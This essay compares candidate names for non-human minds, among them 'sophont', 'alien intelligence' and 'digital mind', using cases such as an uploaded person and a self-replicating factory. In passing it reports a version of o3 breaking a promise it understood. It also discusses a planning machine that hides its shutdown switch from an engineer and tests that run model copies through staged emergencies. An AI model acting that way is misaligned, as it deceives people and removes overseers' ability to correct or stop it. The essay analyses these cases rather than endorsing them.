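| Corporation | No | No, but it can do many things at once | In part, through its members and the law | Yes | Only those of its members |
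| Self-replicating factory | Its program, yes; its machinery, roughly | It depends on the machinery | No | Yes, though it wants nothing | No |

The factory acquires resources as relentlessly as Omohundro's chess robot, but for a different reason, and the remedies differ. A threat of punishment might deter the robot, because it considers the consequences of its actions, but would be useless against the factory, which doesn't. The factory also couldn't anticipate being shut down and hide the switch from an engineer, so it is easier to turn off than a much less destructive machine that could plan.

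The language model gets more of its values from humans than the ape does, even though the ape is our close relative, because the model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing about right and wrong. But a model can learn human values without acting on them. Unlike an ape, which might not understand what a promise is, the late version of o3 understood its promise and still broke it.

The spam filter also learned from people, since users labelled the messages. But it has no values, because it only predicts which messages people will call junk and doesn't choose between outcomes.

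The upload is the only mind in the table that people can copy exactly and that may also have strong moral claims. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) treat the safety of thinking machines and their moral status as separate questions, but for an upload they have to be considered together. Engineers can run a thousand copies of a language model through a staged emergency, see which ones behave badly, and delete them all. The same test would work very well on the copy of Ana, but if the copy is conscious, it would also mean deceiving and killing a thousand people.

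## Names for non-human intelligences as a group

Some safety arguments apply to uploads, uplifted apes, hive minds and language model agents alike, so a writer may want one name for all of them. "Artificial intelligence" is a poor candidate, since it includes spam filters and leaves out the ape. People have suggested at least seven others, usually with a narrower purpose in mind. A good name for the group would meet four criteria:

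1. It covers everything the speaker means to talk about.
2. It leaves out everything else.
3. It supports inference, so that someone who learns that a thing belongs to the group can expect something further of it.
4. It leaves disputed questions open, such as whether the members are conscious or hostile.

The third criterion is projectibility. The fourth is needed because a speaker can win an argument unfairly by choosing a loaded name, as politicians try to do when they call an inheritance tax a "death tax".

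The criteria often conflict. "Copper" supports many more predictions than "metal", but only because it covers fewer things. A name that covers both a copy of a retired teacher and a clever ape probably won't support many predictions.

### "Non-human intelligence"

"Non-human intelligence" has no particular inventor. People use it for animals, machines and any intelligent life on other planets, so it covers most of the intended group. A 2024 interview with the historian Yuval Noah Harari in the IMF's magazine uses it for AI alone. The term works less well for the copy of Ana, because a judge who called the copy a non-human intelligence would already have decided whether it was human, which might be the question before the court.

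The name also describes its members only by what they are not. *Selling Nonapples* (Yudkowsky, 2008) illustrates the problem with a story about builders whose wooden wagon keeps catching fire. One of them proposes making it from "nonwood", and also taking nonapples to market, since people buy far more nonapples than apples. Apples are similar in price, size and use, but nonapples include both pianos and petrol, so a merchant who decides to sell nonapples still has to choose a product.

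Information theory gives a way to measure the difference. If a listener thought beforehand that a statement had probability P of being true, then learning that it is true provides

information = −log₂ P

in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that could equally well have gone either way. Suppose a shop stocks 1,000 items and 10 of them are apples. If someone has picked an item at random, learning that it is an apple provides −log₂(0.01), or about 6.6 bits. Learning that it isn't an apple provides −log₂(0.99), or about 0.015 bits.

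A commenter called Yvain defended nonapples, arguing that when people are stuck on a tempting but useless idea, telling them to avoid it may be most of the help they need. The formula supports this, because the value of a statement depends on what the listener expected. A reader who is 99% sure that a person wrote a letter gets 6.6 bits from learning that the author wasn't human, as much as the shopper got from "apple". "Non-human" is therefore a good correction for someone who assumed that every mind is like ours. But it is useful only once, and a reader who has dropped that assumption still doesn't know whether the author can be copied, gets hungry or keeps promises.

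Another commenter pointed out that a name based on what something isn't can gain a specific meaning through use. Yudkowsky had complained about the term "asynchronous" programming, which literally means any programming that isn't synchronous, but programmers use it for a fairly specific family of methods. "Non-human intelligence" has also gained a more specific meaning, at least in American politics, where it is now strongly associated with UFOs.

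A July 2023 Senate proposal to release government files about UFOs included a definition of "non-human intelligence" (Congressional Record, 2023). The *Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena Disclosure Act of 2025* (Schumer, Rounds and Gillibrand, 2025), a later version of the proposal, defines the term as "any sentient intelligent non-human lifeform regardless of nature or ultimate origin" that people may presume responsible for *unidentified anomalous phenomena* (the official term for UFOs and similar sightings) or "of which the Federal Government has become aware".

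*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Burlison, 2026) proposed the same definition to the House of Representatives. The House adopted the amendment on 22 July as part of the annual defence bill, according to *House Adopts Burlison Amendment Establishing UAP Disclosure Framework* (Office of Rep. Eric Burlison, 2026). It isn't law, and the UFO magazine Aliens reported in *House Passes UFO Disclosure Bill by Four Votes* (2026) that by late November the Senate had not debated it and negotiators were still deciding what to do with it.

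Because of the word "or", the definition doesn't require any connection with UFOs. Dolphins would meet it, since they are sentient, intelligent and not human, and the federal government is aware of them. Schumer and colleagues also list the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration among the agencies whose records on non-human intelligence must go to a public collection. Read literally, this would include the agency's studies of dolphins. Burlison would have the government take over privately held "biological evidence of non-human intelligence", which on the same reading might include a private zoo's chimpanzees. The definition is too broad on its own, although a judge is unlikely to read it this way because the rest of the text makes the subject obvious.

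It is also too narrow for AI, since a language model is hardly a "lifeform" and whether any machine is sentient is disputed. The term therefore has different meanings in the IMF's interview and the proposed law, and the things it refers to may not overlap. This makes it ambiguous as well as negative, and a senator could mistake a safety researcher's letter about non-human intelligence for one about UFOs.

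### "Alien intelligence"

Kevin Kelly and Harari prefer "alien intelligence", which also has the initials AI. In an answer for Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Kelly expected people to manufacture an alien intelligence within 200 years, whether or not they met one from space. He thought dealing with such minds would take a new skill, and mentioned people's unease about accepting mathematical proofs by computer. On the podcast Hunger for Wholeness, Kelly uses "artificial alien" for an imagined robot that has a body, awareness and intelligence but isn't human. He mainly wants people to stop expecting machines to think like humans.

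According to CleanTechnica (2024), Harari thinks AI is becoming less artificial because it depends less on human designs, and more alien because it can operate without human input or control. He also thinks "human-level intelligence" is a misleading measure of its progress.

Language models learn mostly from human writing rather than following rules that engineers wrote by hand. A model can write a decent letter of condolence because it has learned from a vast number of sentences by people who knew what grief was like. A visitor from another planet, however clever, would have no idea what to write. Having read many human letters therefore helps more in predicting what a language model will write about a funeral than having thought about extraterrestrials.

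"Alien" is a better description of how such a model works. It processes text in ways that even its makers can't fully explain, and it can fail at things that any child finds easy. The name also suits systems that learned without human examples, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which in 2017 learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself. If companies train language models more by trial and error and less on human text, "alien" may fit them better. For now it fits how the models work but not what they learn from, and someone who hears the name can't tell which is meant.

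The name does badly on the fourth criterion. Fortune (2023) quotes Harari asking people to imagine that an alien species will arrive in five years. The aliens may be nice and may cure cancer, but they will take away our power to control the world. He says people would be terrified, and that we are in this situation now, except that the threat comes from California. The comparison allows for kind aliens but assumes they will be in charge, which is what people who worry about AI need to show. A reviewer on the blog I'd Rather Be Writing admires the wordplay but also calls it a rhetorical move, which seems fair. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, Harari again calls AI "an alien agent" and not a tool, although many people use it as a tool every day.

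The name "alien intelligence" can also cover too much. The Wolfram Institute's *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology* describes an imaginary spacecraft that observes both the Earth and a planet with swirling patterns on its surface. It relies on Stephen Wolfram's principle of computational equivalence, roughly the idea that almost any process that isn't obviously simple is as sophisticated a computation as any other. On that view, the swirls are as intelligent as we are, and we should call them an alien intelligence. We would then have to count the weather too. The principle may be right about computation, but nobody can negotiate with a storm, so grouping storms with minds would be a mistake for most practical purposes.

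Another problem with the term "alien" is that nobody has ever studied an alien, so the expectations people attach to the word come from films, novels, and their ideas about what is unlike themselves.

### Names that pick out one property

A less ambitious approach is to choose the property that matters for some purpose and put it in the name.

In *Really Powerful Optimization Process*, a short entry in an online encyclopedia of AI safety, Davis, Grognor and greenrd suggest occasionally using the title phrase instead of "superintelligence". They worry that "artificial intelligence" makes people imagine something like a human, when a machine could be quite unlike us and feel nothing, yet still change the future drastically and precisely. Their phrase avoids the question of consciousness completely, so it does better than any other name on the fourth criterion.

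It also doesn't require a mind, so it includes natural selection. People who want a word for minds will count this as a fault, but people worried about unstoppable processes may not, since they would also want to know about a self-replicating factory.

The weak point is "really powerful". Yudkowsky has suggested measuring the power of an optimization process by how small a target it hits:

optimization power = −log₂(share of possible outcomes that are at least as good)

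A machine that sorts a shuffled pack of 52 cards picks out one arrangement from about 8 × 10⁶⁷, or roughly 226 bits, which sounds like a lot for a machine that does nothing else. If we count only two outcomes, sorted and unsorted, and treat them as equally likely, the same machine has a power of one bit. Because the measure depends on how somebody divides up the outcomes, it can't set a threshold for "really powerful" by itself. The phrase also doesn't help much in choosing a defence, because it doesn't distinguish processes that plan from processes that don't.

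Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom used the term *digital minds* in a 2021 essay about how people might share the world with such minds. They asked what would happen if computers ran minds with very strong moral claims, either because there were so many of them or because each could benefit so much from a small amount of resources. The term covers uploads and any AI system that counts as a mind, but not uplifted animals, bees or neurons in a dish.

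"Digital" is useless as a name for the whole group, but it lets people infer a lot about the minds it describes. Someone who learns that a mind is digital can expect that people could copy it, pause it, back it up and, with enough computing power, speed it up. In a town of 10,000 voters, an upload with the right to vote could make 10,001 copies of itself before an election and outvote everyone else. An uplifted ape could not do this, so a lawyer drafting voting rules has a good reason to put it in a different category.

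"Digital mind" is less neutral about consciousness, because some people use "mind" only for things that feel. A writer can add a sentence explaining that the term doesn't imply feeling, but a reader who skips that sentence may conclude that these systems do feel.

The Sentience Institute, an American research group that surveys people about the moral standing of AI, uses *artificial sentience*. A sentient being can have good or bad experiences, so the term covers artificial beings that people could wrong by making them suffer. Sentience is the right property for a law against cruelty to use, because cruelty can make a sentient being suffer however intelligent it is.

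Nobody can yet use the term "artificial sentience" to sort actual machines, because there is no agreed test for sentience, as the dispute over the *Pong*-playing neurons showed. Calling a system "an artificial sentience" assumes that it is sentient, while writing "if this system is sentient" leaves the question open. The term also doesn't indicate whether a system is dangerous, since a program that feels nothing can still break into a hospital's computers. The uplifted ape is certainly sentient, but the term doesn't fit it well, because its intelligence is partly artificial but it could already suffer before anyone altered its genes.

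### "Diverse intelligence" and "sophont"

*Diverse intelligence* is the name of a research programme in which scientists compare cells, slime moulds, insect colonies, animals, people and machines in the hope of finding what they have in common. The Templeton World Charity Foundation has funded work under this name, and Michael Levin is among the scientists who use it.

For that purpose, it helps to have a name that covers nearly everything. A programme that started with a strict definition might exclude the cases that would have shown the definition was wrong. For instance, biologists who refused to compare a bee swarm with a brain would have missed what the two have in common.

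But the name can't also serve as a category. Diversity is a property of a group, so it makes no sense to call one ape "a diverse intelligence". And if people learn that something falls within the programme, they can infer only that some scientist finds it interesting.

*Sophont* comes from science fiction. Poul Anderson used it in stories from the 1960s and credited his wife, Karen Anderson, with inventing it from the Greek for "wise". A sophont is any being that thinks at roughly a human level or above, whatever its body or origin. The word is easy to use in the singular and plural, and unlike "alien" it doesn't suggest the being is strange or hostile.

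The main reason to take the word "sophont" seriously is that it includes humans. The negative names separate humans from everything else, and so group Ana's copy with language models, although it has far more in common with Ana. "Sophont" groups beings by what they can do, so someone who learns that a stranger is a sophont can expect it to understand an offer, to plan, and perhaps to lie. Evidence about how people bargain or break promises is then at least some evidence about how other sophonts do. The drawback is that a writer who wants to exclude ordinary people has to say "non-human sophont", which is another negative name.

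"Sophont" is also vague, since there is no agreed standard for how much thinking is enough. An uplifted ape with the abilities of a four-year-old child would be a borderline case. Language model agents are also hard to classify, because they can discuss a contract in detail but people disagree about whether this amounts to thinking. In the stories, sophonts are nearly always persons with feelings and rights, so a company that called its product a sophont would be suggesting that the product has them too. Hardly anyone outside science fiction knows the word, so a writer has to explain it each time, and some readers will take the subject less seriously because of the word's origin.

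### Four hard cases

The table applies these names to the copy of Ana, an uplifted ape, two people, Albert and Bob, who have merged into one mind, and the factory that copies itself by following a fixed program. The entries are judgements, and reasonable people could dispute several of them.

| Name | Copy of Ana | Uplifted ape | Albert and Bob, merged | Self-replicating factory | What people can predict from it |
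|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-human intelligence | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | No | Almost nothing |
| The same term in the US proposals | Probably not, since it isn't alive | Yes, once the government knows about it | Probably not | No | Little beyond the definition |
| Alien intelligence | Hardly | Hardly | Perhaps | Only if the weather counts too | That human intuitions may fail |
| Really powerful optimization process | Only if it gains great power | Probably not | Only if they gain great power | Yes, if it spreads | That it will push the world towards a narrow set of outcomes |
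| Digital mind | Yes | No | Only if both are uploads | No | That people can copy, pause and store it |
| Artificial sentience | If it is conscious | No, its sentience is natural | Unclear | No | That people can wrong it |
| Diverse intelligence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Nothing in particular |
| Sophont | Yes | Yes, if the uplift went far enough | Yes, as one or as two | No | That people can bargain with it |

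"Sophont" is the best name for a group that includes the three minds and excludes the factory, because it is the only one that fits this group and also supports a useful prediction. But a disaster planner who cares about things that spread faster than anyone can stop them needs to include the factory and could well leave out the ape. Only "really powerful optimization process" roughly fits that group.

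No name in the table covers all four cases, and a name that did would be suspect because the cases have so little in common. Ana's copy would object to being deleted, the ape would get hungry, Albert and Bob might quarrel about a contract, and the factory would go on mining ore. The main thing they share is that people bring them up in discussions of what might come after, or alongside, ordinary human beings, which is little help in predicting how any of them would behave.

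### Doing without a group name

A writer could also use no group name and state the relevant property each time. Yudkowsky's *Taboo Your Words* (2008) recommends a similar exercise for people stuck in an argument, in which they ban the disputed word and its synonyms and instead describe what they expect to observe and how they think the thing in question works. The title refers to a party game in which a player has to get a partner to say a word such as "baseball" without using it or obvious clues such as "bat" and "hit".

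The essay's first example is the puzzle about whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. When the two sides can't use the word "sound", one says that the tree causes vibrations in the air and the other says that nobody has the experience of hearing it, and they find that they agree. But banning the word "human" won't settle a disagreement about whether Socrates will die after drinking hemlock, because the two sides expect different things to happen.

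A shared term can also hide disagreement. Yudkowsky guessed that if you asked a group of futurists whether there would be artificial intelligence in thirty years, at least half would say yes and congratulate each other on agreeing. If you then banned the term and asked what they expected to see, they might find that they disagreed sharply. The surveys in which forecasts for two nearly identical milestones differed by 69 years support his guess.

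The same method works for the hard cases. Suppose two engineers argue about whether the copy of Ana is an AI. Someone could ask each of them whether the copy could be running on a thousand computers by Friday, and whether it would take a bribe. If they give the same answers, they were arguing about a word. If one expects it to behave like Ana and the other expects it to behave like a chatbot, they disagree about how faithfully Ana was copied.

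Yudkowsky also warns against inventing a new word to replace the banned one, and all the names in the table are such replacements. People who disagree about whether something is an AI can easily disagree about whether it is a sophont. "Really powerful optimization process" is clumsy, perhaps because it comes closest to being a description.

The exercise has limits, because a description can also contain disputed words. If people disagree about whether a chess program "plans", they have to ban that word too, and continue until they reach something both sides would recognise if they saw it. Philosophers have a similar practice, which *Rationalist Taboo* calls "unpacking", of expanding a doubtful term into its parts instead of replacing it with a synonym. The exercise is also easy to misuse against an opponent. Most people couldn't explain the colour red without using colour words, but that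 doesn't mean they are confused about it or that red doesn't exist. Similarly, someone who can't define "mind" on demand may still know a good deal about minds.

The other cost is length. Take the sentence:

*Governments should spend more on reducing AI risk.*

Without the term, it might become:

*Governments should spend more on keeping software that can plan and copy itself under the control of the people who run it.*

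The first version has 8 words and the second has 22. From the 14 extra words, a reader learns that the writer isn't talking about spam filters, job losses or faked photographs, any of which could come under "AI risk". The second version excludes the ape because it isn't software, so the writer has to decide whether that was intended. It includes Ana's copy, which is software that can plan and could copy itself. This should make the writer uncomfortable, because they are now recommending that whoever owns the computer keep control of what may be a person. The first version had the same implication for anyone who counts uploads as AI, but it was much harder to notice.

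This adds little length to a single sentence, but in a book that mentions AI risk 500 times, it would add 7,000 words and exhaust the reader. Repeating the property only where the argument depends on it is safer than defining a short term once, because by the sixth chapter both the writer and the reader may have slipped back to the term's ordinary meaning. A chapter on how quickly a threat could spread needs to mention copying, and a chapter on whether threats or treaties would work needs to mention planning. The ape is relevant only to the second of these chapters.
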